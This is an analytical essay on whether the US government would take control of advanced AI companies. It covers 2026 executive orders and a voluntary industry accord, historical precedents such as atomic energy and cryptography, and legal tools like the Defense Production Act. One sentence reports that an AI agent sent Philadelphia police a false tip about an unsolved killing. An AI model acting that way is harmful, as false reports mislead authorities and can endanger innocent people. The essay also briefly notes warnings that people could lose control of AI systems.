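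Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. Officials had briefed Sacks, who had left his formal post, and he had signalled that he could accept the order. Late on Wednesday he began to object. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly called as well. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, with some guests already on their way to Washington, and told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker".

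Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reports that Sacks and the executives argued companies would feel compelled to wait for clearance regardless of the order's wording. Sacks added that a later administration could turn the system into a weapon. Officials answered that the order would not bind a later administration anyway, which is true but hardly reassuring, since that administration could also write a stricter order. Sacks's point about clearance looked stronger a month later, when OpenAI limited its new models to customers the government had cleared.

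Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained, according to enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account based on the Washington Post's reporting. One of the Post's sources also said Trump decided after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. Sacks's call was therefore probably the most important. Sacks had changed his own mind overnight, which no forecaster could have predicted.

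But the industry's victory lasted twelve days. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) calls the order Trump signed on 2 June near-identical to the abandoned one, with the 90 days cut to 30, though some companies had wanted 14. Lobbyists had delayed and weakened the policy, but the worry behind it remained. Between early May and mid-June the administration considered compulsory review, settled on a voluntary 90-day system, dropped it, adopted a 30-day version, and then forced Anthropic's best models off the market. A forecast based on American policy on any given day in those weeks would soon have been wrong.

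Fear of hacking brought AI safety to the president's attention. The June order called for security agencies and the Treasury to help build a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Engadget mentions another possible motive, a voter backlash over jobs and electricity bills. People in the White House could have acted on either motive without believing in superintelligence.

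### Warnings from the companies

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems and that criminals could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He proposed international cooperation and outside evaluators inside every company, and said Anthropic would adopt the evaluators whatever others did. Musk and Altman, who also head AI companies, said the same day that they shared his concerns. Altman added that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027, and that its officials had discussed pausing tests to make the technology safer.

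Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session.

The people who knew most about the technology had publicly told the government that it was dangerous, so its response is hard to blame on missing information. But Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave a more interesting reply than Trump's. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He also suspected their motives, because a company whose product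 enabled a serious cyberattack could face enormous liability claims.

He had some reason to be suspicious, since a company's warnings can be as self-serving as its assurances. If officials discount both, they need evidence from somebody else. The government had a testing centre to provide it, and the centre had tested unreleased models. Yet one of the president's senior technology advisers was saying publicly that he could not see what was in the labs. Either the centre's findings had not reached him, or he did not think they settled anything.

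Trump did act, though not to slow AI development. Associated Press reports that a series of policy changes came after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about AI, which suggests that one employee's departure may have had an influence out of proportion to any new information it gave officials. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the voluntary accord on safety audits. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had reportedly helped to stop the order on government testing.

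The accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these gives government testers anything to examine. The companies have since promised that the committees will meet by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. In October Trump also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the SI Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). AI had gained priority by then, but the accord left most of the checking to the companies, which is odd if the president thought they might lose control of what they were building.

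### A government that says "super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. It therefore covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. The order changes no statute and imposes no duty on companies.

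Trump's reasons for renaming AI predated the alarm over Mythos. Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* reports that he called for a new name in July 2025 because he disliked anything "artificial". By November 2026 he was also trying to repair AI's poor public image, and he announced that the financial regulator would make the term "super intelligence" compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). In the same month that he ordered the change, he had dismissed fears that AI might escape human control.

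One provision of the order could matter. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which Arnold & Porter note could change which products fall under existing laws if Congress adopted it. A definition limited to systems that outperform people would mean that somebody in government had thought about how those systems differ from others. Only Congress can make that change, and the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal.

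The renaming also makes a common measure of official attention less reliable: the number of politicians who use "AGI" or "superintelligence" in speeches and official documents each year. This measure was always rough, because a politician may use a word to mock it or because a lobbyist supplied it. Since 29 September 2026, a rise in the count may mean only that civil servants are following instructions. Budgets, staff and access to unreleased models are better evidence, because a government has to give something up to provide them. By that standard, a testing centre with $10 million and no permanent head is better evidence of how much attention the government is paying than the new name is.

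### Whether an accident would settle the matter

Many people who expect governments to intervene think a visible disaster would make officials pay enough attention to AI. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid is one version of this view, but the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 support it better. George W. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and his administration would almost certainly not have invaded Iraq before the attacks, but it did so about eighteen months after them.

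But Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks. A group of Republicans had been arguing for regime change there since the late 1990s, and the attacks made their case more persuasive. Officials who were now terrified that terrorists might get weapons of mass destruction wrongly convinced themselves that Iraq was making them. The attacks had changed the government's priorities in a day without making its beliefs more accurate. An AI disaster could likewise bring to power people who fear an AI takeover, or people who mainly want to beat China, regardless of what caused the disaster.

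Some disasters lead to little change in policy. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Covid killed more than a million Americans. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic, but Congress never provided most of the money. Washington was well informed about both disasters, but gun-rights groups were well organised, and once the worst of Covid had passed, preparing for another pandemic had to compete with other priorities.

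AI companies are at least as well organised as the gun lobby, and after an accident they could make Johnson's argument about China just as easily. The cause of the accident might also be unclear. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, its developer could blame the customer who deployed it, the customer could blame a hacker, and each would have some evidence.

Smaller incidents in 2026 are only weak evidence of how governments would respond to a much larger one. AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks, and an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The administration responded with the voluntary accord and has not explained how it will check that companies keep to it. But nobody died because of the false tip, and people might react very differently to an incident with thousands of victims.

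An AI can also draw official attention without causing an accident. The capabilities of Mythos worried officials enough that they drafted an order within weeks. A demonstration that a minister can watch may be nearly as persuasive as a disaster, at least for a danger she already understands. It is harder to think of a demonstration that would persuade her that a company was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage before the company had gained it.

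Voters can also raise the priority of AI without any single shocking event. After the November elections, the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026). Voters angry about electricity bills are unlikely to demand that the government take charge of superintelligence, but they make it less risky for a politician to confront AI companies.

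A frightened government's response will probably depend on the plans it already has, as it did in 2001. If a serious accident happened early in 2027, officials could take up one of the bills that would let them block a dangerous model. Congress could also turn the September accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, into law, an option the accord's text mentions.

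## How governments treated earlier powerful technologies

Governments' past decisions about powerful new technologies are some of the best evidence about what they would do with an advanced AI project. But a forecaster can easily support almost any prediction by choosing the right precedent, such as the atomic bomb for a government takeover or encryption software for governments giving up.

### Choosing a fair comparison

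In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policymakers had handled earlier events that resembled the arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features that would make an event a good comparison:

1. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
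2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people everywhere.

Most of the events Sinick examined were poor matches for advanced AI. Climate change mainly harms poor people in poor countries, so policymakers have less personal reason to prevent it. Solar storms can damage power grids, but even the highest damage estimate he found, $30 billion a year, was far too small for a close comparison. Smallpox had been killing people for millennia before governments set out to eradicate it, so the timing of the threat was not a surprise.

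The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. It hurt a wide range of people, including many powerful ones, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each could leave them to another. Sinick thought officials might neglect AI for similar reasons, and concluded that the crisis was a small but significant reason to doubt that they would handle it well. He based this on a single book by the economist Alan Blinder. MIRI called the investigation shallow and drew no confident conclusions from it.

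Sinick was asking whether policymakers would act wisely, not whether they would act at all. The same crisis suggests that they would intervene. In ten days of September 2008, US officials who had done little to prevent the crisis intervened in some of the largest financial companies in the world. They took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and agreed to take almost 80% of the insurer AIG.

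MIRI's six criteria also leave out who controls the technology. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, puts control at the centre of its model of "strategic general purpose technologies", which have uses across the economy, could make a great deal of money and matter to national security. The model's three actors are the state, which wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers; companies, which want profit; and researchers, who want to do research.

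In Leung's model, the state pays for much of the early research because the rewards are too uncertain for private investors. Once the technology looks profitable, companies take over the funding and soon know more about it than the government does. Eventually a few companies dominate the market, and a shock such as an accident or an attack often leads to new regulation. The state therefore depends increasingly on the companies while trying harder to stop them from spreading the technology abroad.

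Leung found that the model fitted the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography fairly well. But she had refined the model using the same three histories, so the fit is weaker evidence than it sounds. Her predictions about AI are a better test. In 2019 she expected AI companies to face growing legal restrictions, especially export controls, although many people thought such companies were too powerful to regulate. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 fit that prediction.

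Leung left out nuclear technology because it has too few uses to count as general purpose. It still belongs in this comparison because people who predict a government AI project often have the atomic bomb in mind.

### Atomic energy

The US Army ran the wartime atomic bomb programme, with companies and universities working under contract. Officials had been slow to take fission seriously, but its importance was clear after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Within a year Congress had passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to control the technology. The Michigan Law Review article *Nuclear Power* describes the result as a government monopoly over the core of nuclear technology.

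The law banned private ownership of plants that made fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that can release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. It exempted research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later, and had to pay the owners fair compensation. Americans also could not produce fissionable material abroad, and they needed a licence to trade in mined uranium ore.

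US control of atomic energy is the clearest example of a state monopoly over a powerful technology, but not a very good example of nationalisation. The government had paid for the bomb programme and already controlled it. Congress mostly kept companies out of an industry that did not yet exist, so few owners lost anything. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would be taking a working business from its investors, which is much harder.

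The monopoly began to loosen after eight years. By the early 1950s, critics complained that the law shut out private enterprise and kept too much secret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. There was also less to protect through secrecy, because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953. Another entry, *Atomic Energy Acts*, adds that Republicans, who by then held the majority on the responsible congressional committee, had always favoured private ownership.

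The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors and apply for commercial licences, but the government kept legal title to the fuel and other nuclear material inside them for another ten years. Congress never opened nuclear weapons to private business. Governments have used air strikes against some foreign nuclear programmes, but the United States controlled nuclear technology at home through law alone.

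### Cryptography

Until the 1970s governments did nearly all serious research on cryptography, the science of secret codes. In the United States, the main centre was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. In 1976 two Stanford University researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a cryptographic method that anyone could use.

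Previously, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In *public-key cryptography*, each person has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encode a message with the published key, but only the private key can decode it, so strangers can communicate securely. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon produced a practical version called RSA. It relies on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but has great difficulty recovering them from the product.

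NSA officials feared that good codes would spread and leave them unable to read foreign messages. They responded within about a year, as Leung recounts. In 1977 they told the National Science Foundation, which funded most of the public research, that the law gave the NSA exclusive control over work on cryptography. A director at the foundation challenged this, and the officials settled for reviewing grant proposals. That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption could break federal law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency issued orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to block patent applications from two researchers outside government. It withdrew both orders after protests from a university and in the press.

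The NSA did better when it asked for cooperation. In the early 1980s a panel of academics rejected compulsory review of research papers but accepted a voluntary system. Many researchers sent in their work, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers.

The NSA also had more success with IBM, one of the few companies then doing research on cryptography. IBM's design became the government's Data Encryption Standard in 1977, after the company cut the length of its key by more than half at the NSA's insistence. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible keys, so a short key is far easier to find by trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a key this way with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

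By the 1990s the dispute had moved from research papers to products. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but export controls generally limited them to weaker versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Volunteers abroad, including in Amsterdam and Auckland, helped improve it. In 1993 federal investigators began a criminal inquiry into whether Zimmermann had broken the export laws. They dropped it in 1996, by which time anyone with an internet connection could get a copy of PGP.

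President Bill Clinton's administration tried a compromise in 1993. Its Clipper chip would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but the government would hold copies of the keys so that police with a court order could listen. All but two of the 320 public comments were negative. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could tap, and researchers at AT&T found a way to bypass the key system. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 of the devices, and other buyers bought fewer than 8,000.

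The export controls lasted longer, but they hurt American companies without keeping encryption from foreigners. One count in the 1990s found 210 encryption products made abroad and 288 made in the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a researcher who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the controls violated his right to free speech, and won in two courts. The government relaxed the rules in 1998 and largely abandoned them in January 2000.

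Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been secretly weakening commercial encryption products after its public efforts to get access failed.

The FBI thought that, before they failed, the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products, even within the United States. A government worried about superintelligence might highly value a few years' delay, so a policy can be worth having even if it eventually fails.

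### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined pieces of DNA from different sources and had bacteria copy the result. This *recombinant DNA* technique gave scientists a general way to move genes between species. Some worried that bacteria carrying dangerous genes might escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

The scientists acted before the government did. That July, participants at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and in 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to the experiments that worried them most. The halt lasted until February 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California. Their agenda did not include biological weapons, but they agreed on safety rules that required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them.

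According to Leung, the meeting felt urgent partly because the researchers were impatient to resume work and feared that the public or the government would step in if they ignored safety. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the scientists' approach. The guidelines applied to research that the NIH funded, so a university that broke them could lose its grants, but a privately funded company did not have to follow them.

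A city council did stop some of the research. In July 1976 the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are based, halted the riskier experiments for three months, and it later extended the halt. A panel of local residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended that the work go ahead with safeguards. In February 1977 the council made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Leung describes this as the first American legislation on recombinant DNA.

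Congress looked likely to follow. Members introduced sixteen bills in 1978, but none passed, partly because researchers lobbied against them and said they had earlier exaggerated the risks. Politicians were also starting to see biotechnology as a valuable industry. The NIH still uses and revises its guidelines, so the scientists' system has lasted half a century.

AI companies tried something similar in September 2026, when they signed their voluntary accord on safety audits while Congress was considering stricter rules. But the biologists stopped their most worrying experiments before writing any rules, whereas the accord does not require the companies to stop anything.

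### OTRAG

Orbital Transport und Raketen AG (OTRAG) was a private West German company that tried to launch satellites cheaply in the 1970s. Its founder, Lutz Kayser, planned to build large rockets by bundling many simple, identical units. In 1975 and 1976 he negotiated the lease of a huge area in eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as a launch site. He went ahead even though two of his advisers, the rocket engineers Wernher von Braun and Kurt Debus, feared that Zaire might acquire missile technology from the site.

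OTRAG launched its first test rocket in May 1977. A rocket that can carry a satellite can also carry a warhead, and rumours soon spread. The reporter Tad Szulc alleged that the company was a front for secret West German tests of cruise missiles and longer-range ballistic missiles, according to Reason's *African Deception* (1978). The Soviet Union reportedly positioned two spy satellites to watch the site, according to The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites from jungle* (2020). France also had a commercial worry, because it was the main funder of Ariane, a European rocket that OTRAG hoped to undercut.

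The matter soon reached the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who asked the CIA about OTRAG on a Saturday in the spring of 1978. The agency's director sent him an assessment the following Tuesday, along with what was said to be a copy of OTRAG's contract with Zaire. According to the director's covering note, released as the CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978), a Paris magazine had published the contract the previous August.

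Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, cancelled the lease in 1979, about two years after the first launch. Accounts differ on whether he was persuaded by the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, or by France and the Soviet Union. OTRAG then moved to Libya, which did little to ease concerns, and it never put a satellite into orbit. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) links the affair to the kind of danger that governments later addressed in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement to limit the spread of missiles.

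Szulc's allegation was probably false. *The dictator's rocketeer*, a history of the company, treats the company as a genuine attempt at commercial spaceflight and attributes its failure as much to government opposition as to technical shortcomings. But even an honest rocket company could have helped Zaire or Libya build missiles, so the governments' concerns were partly reasonable.

West Germany had legal authority over OTRAG and Zaire had legal authority over its launch site, but neither would protect the project, so no foreign government had to attack it. An AI company that builds data centres abroad could be vulnerable in the same way, because a rival state can pressure the host country instead of the company's own government.

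### What seems to matter

| Case | Who ran the work | What alarmed officials | Time to act | What governments did | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | The US Army and its contractors | The atomic bomb | A year after Hiroshima | Created a state monopoly | Partly: opened to companies in 1954, except for weapons |
| Cryptography | Academics, then software companies | Codes they could not break | About a year after the 1976 breakthrough | Pressed researchers and restricted exports | No: largely abandoned by 2000 |
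| Recombinant DNA | University biologists | Escape of dangerous organisms | Three years after the first experiment | Attached safety rules to grants; one city called a halt | The rules did; the halt lasted seven months |
| OTRAG | One private company | Spread of missiles | Two years after the first launch | Pressed Zaire to end the lease | Yes in Zaire, but the company moved to Libya |

A technology's military use seems to determine which officials get involved. Intelligence agencies and foreign ministries took an interest in codes and rockets, while the biologists dealt mainly with a health agency and a city council. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the armed forces had little reason to claim the new technique. But after somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on biological research and on which foreign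 scientists could take part.

But the state may not keep control of a technology just because it has a military use. Meyer had described codes as "modern weapons technologies" in his letter to the conference organisers, and the NSA still lost the public argument. Security officials are likely to try to control AI they regard as a weapon, but they may not succeed.

Governments' success in controlling a technology seems to depend more on whether other people can copy it. A bomb programme needs enormous plants and rare material, and OTRAG needed somewhere to launch its rockets, but PGP was a file anybody could pass on. Recombinant DNA is the exception, since the rules held even though any good laboratory could repeat the technique. Most of the biologists relied on federal grants, so officials could control their funding instead.

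AI becomes easy to copy only once somebody has trained the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off when the government orders it to, which helps explain why export controls worked on Anthropic overnight after failing to contain PGP. Export controls would achieve much less against a model that its developer had already released for anyone to download.

A technology should also be easier to control if only a few organisations have it. The NSA could get what it wanted from IBM in the 1970s, but twenty years later it could not do the same with the makers of several hundred encryption products. The early academics were an exception, because very few people outside government were working on public-key cryptography in 1977, yet the agency could not silence them. They had universities to defend them and a strong claim to free speech. Having few opponents probably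 helps a government only if it also has some leverage over them.

OTRAG had little leverage over anyone. West Germany was already a partner in the Ariane programme and did not need OTRAG's rockets, so it lost very little when the company failed. SpaceX later succeeded as a private rocket company in the United States, with the American government as a major customer. The contrast suggests that states protect the companies they need.

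Atomic energy suggests otherwise. The US government needed industrial companies to run its nuclear plants, but Congress still required the government to own the plants and let the Atomic Energy Commission hire companies to operate them. Leung found something similar in aerospace, where the state relied on companies like Boeing and Lockheed Martin but kept unusual power over them because they could not survive without its contracts. The government's power may depend on which side could more easily manage without the other. AI companies have many private customers, so losing government contracts would hurt them less than it would hurt Lockheed Martin. But the government can also cut them off from foreign customers, as it did with Anthropic.

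With only four cases, it is easy to find a factor that seems to explain each result, so these factors are probably more useful as questions to ask about an AI project than as rules for predicting what will happen to it.

### The technologies governments left alone

A more serious problem with using these cases to predict intervention is that they are well known largely because governments acted. When officials ignore a technology, they leave no secret letter, court case or cancelled lease for historians to write about.

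This can greatly distort the apparent rate of intervention. Suppose governments intervened in 20 out of 100 powerful technologies, and historians wrote about 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. A reader who knew only of those 19 cases would see intervention in 79% of them, although the true rate would be 20%. Adding other famous examples, such as Libra, the digital currency that Facebook proposed in 2019 and regulators opposed, would not correct the error.

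Leung chose her cases systematically, but her method does not solve this problem. She passed over microprocessors and lasers partly because she rated their relevance to security as low. In her view, relevance to security "guarantees the involvement of the state". By choosing technologies with this feature, she could study how states get involved but not how often they do. A fairer test would first list technologies that people at the time considered dangerous, then check what governments did about them.

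Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The two patent applicants of 1978 are known because their cases became public and the NSA backed down. An inventor who obeyed a secrecy order would probably not appear in any history. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and the agency kept this secret until 1997. The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often governments intervene, but they may underestimate how often those interventions succeed.

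## What powers a government has over an AI company at home

Existing laws already allow the US government to do much of what people who expect intervention predict. Congress wrote most of these laws for other purposes, such as supplying an army or freezing an enemy's money, so it is unclear how far they would apply to an AI project. US laws matter more than any other country's because most leading AI companies are American.

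### Buying and vetting

A government's mildest power over an AI company is as a customer. An agency that buys an AI model can insist on security tests, on where the supplier stores data and on what the agency may use the model for. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to bid. After it signs, standard clauses let the government cancel at any time and pay only for work already done, not for expected profit. The Pentagon can also label a company a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

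The Constitution limits the government's use of contracts as a punishment. The Supreme Court ruled in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the right to free speech protects independent contractors too. The case concerned a Kansas rubbish haulier who had criticised county officials.

A company that wants classified work needs a security clearance. The government vets some of its senior managers and everyone who will see classified information. If foreigners own enough of the company to influence it, officials can insist on arrangements that keep those owners out of its decisions. A refusal is very hard to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

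But these rules apply only to classified information, and the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces, pays for or controls. A researcher training a commercial model with private money needs no clearance. Aschenbrenner's plan to move the leading researchers to a secure site would therefore require the companies' agreement or a stronger power.

### Compelled contracts

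The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets a president give companies orders that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

The Act lets the government place priority orders, which a company must accept if it can fill them and must deliver before serving other customers. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these orders a year. The Act also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations, officials can reserve a factory's capacity for future government orders, cap the amount of something available for a particular use, or direct a company to stop making a product. The government has used allocation far less often than priority orders.

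The Act has several limits. It excludes employment contracts, so officials cannot use it to make a researcher work for them. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, so an AI company could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product from the one it sells. That argument became important early in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. A president can control the general distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in a less disruptive way. Congress must also keep renewing most of the Act, which gives it regular chances to narrow these powers.

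### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the president can freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest and block dealings with foreigners. An American AI company could be subject to these powers through its foreign investors, customers or data centres.

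The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a poor tool for controlling a company whose work is dangerous in itself, because it applies only to threats from abroad. It lets the government freeze property but not take ownership of it, except from certain foreigners during an armed conflict or after an attack. It also exempts "informational materials". Two federal courts relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's attempt to use the Act against the video app TikTok, and an AI company could argue that the exemption covers its model's answers too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that most of the justices do not see it as a general power over the economy. The export controls on Anthropic in June rested on a different law.

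### Seizure and the steel case

No general law lets a president seize a company because its product is dangerous. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Some narrower powers remain. The Selective Service Act lets a president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over and run the plant of a company that fails to supply them. The Communications Act lets him take control of wire communication facilities if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. Neither law mentions AI, so a court would have to decide whether a model is an "article" under the first or a data centre is a communications facility under the second.

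A president who seized an AI company without such a law would face the precedent of the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. A few hours before the strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The existing managers kept running them for the government. Truman cited no specific law and relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief.

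The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither allowed this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress's wishes. By that standard, a president's power to seize OpenAI today would be uncertain, or weakest if a judge read the lapse of the old requisition power as a refusal by Congress. If Congress passed a law authorising the seizure, the steel case would be little help to the company.

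The case took 55 days from Truman's order to seize the steel mills to the final ruling, which was fast for a court. The steelmakers got their mills back largely unchanged. An AI company could win just as quickly and still lose a great deal, because officials might have copied its model and learned its methods in the meantime.

### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This is normally the market price, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Payment does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful, but if the seizure is lawful, the owner can usually only ask for money, often years later.

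Taking over a leading AI company would be very expensive. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion implies that the whole company is worth about $852 billion. Even a temporary takeover could be expensive. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the government owed the owner compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building.

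A government pays much less if it restricts a business without taking it over. In 1942 officials closed most American gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. Officials who want to stop an AI project therefore have a strong financial reason to restrict it without taking ownership.

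### Ending private training without a takeover

The government might be able to stop companies from training frontier models just by controlling chips and contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to monopolise the computing power that training requires. This would effectively ban companies from training these models, although shareholders would still own the companies.

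Suppose a company rents a million chips from cloud providers. Half of them answer customers' questions, and the other half are about to spend four months training its next model, a total of 2 million chip-months. The government could then act in four steps:

1. The president finds that advanced chips are scarce, that defence needs them, and that the government cannot get enough in the ordinary market.
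2. The Commerce Department places priority orders with chip makers and cloud providers, so that a government AI project gets new chips first.
3. An allocation order moves 450,000 of the company's training chips to that project.
4. Officials offer the company a contract to do its research there, on the government's terms.

The company still has its shares, staff, patents and existing products. But with 50,000 chips left for training, its next model would take 40 months instead of four and would be far out of date by the time it was finished. The company could move chips from serving paying customers to training, but officials could then cap the number that anyone may use for training. Its leaders would probably accept the contract.

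The company might get little compensation. In the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a firm that had contracted to buy some of the steel cheaply never received it. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the firm was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. An AI company that rents its chips is in a similar position. One that owns its chips, as Google does, would have a better claim.

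A court might doubt the president's finding that the government had no less disruptive way to get its chips. It might also decide that officials were using the DPA to stop other people from having chips, when the law exists to obtain things for defence. This objection would be very strong if the requisitioned chips sat idle, but much weaker if a real government project was using them. Judges could also apply the *major questions doctrine*, under which they expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to limit the regulation of power stations. It could matter here because Congress was plainly not thinking about whether to close a private AI industry when it passed the DPA in 1950.

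Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow such measures, but notes that people dispute whether they would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Judges are often reluctant to overrule a president on defence, so the plan might well survive during a war or an obvious emergency. In ordinary times, it would probably fail if the government tried all of it at once. Orders that each took a modest share of the chips would be much harder to challenge.

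### Soft nationalisation

Since 2024 some researchers have argued that soft nationalisation is the most likely path for American AI. They expect the government to choose from many measures as national security concerns grow. It might start by monitoring a company's work, then vet its staff and customers, then limit its use of computing power, and perhaps finally place officials in its management.

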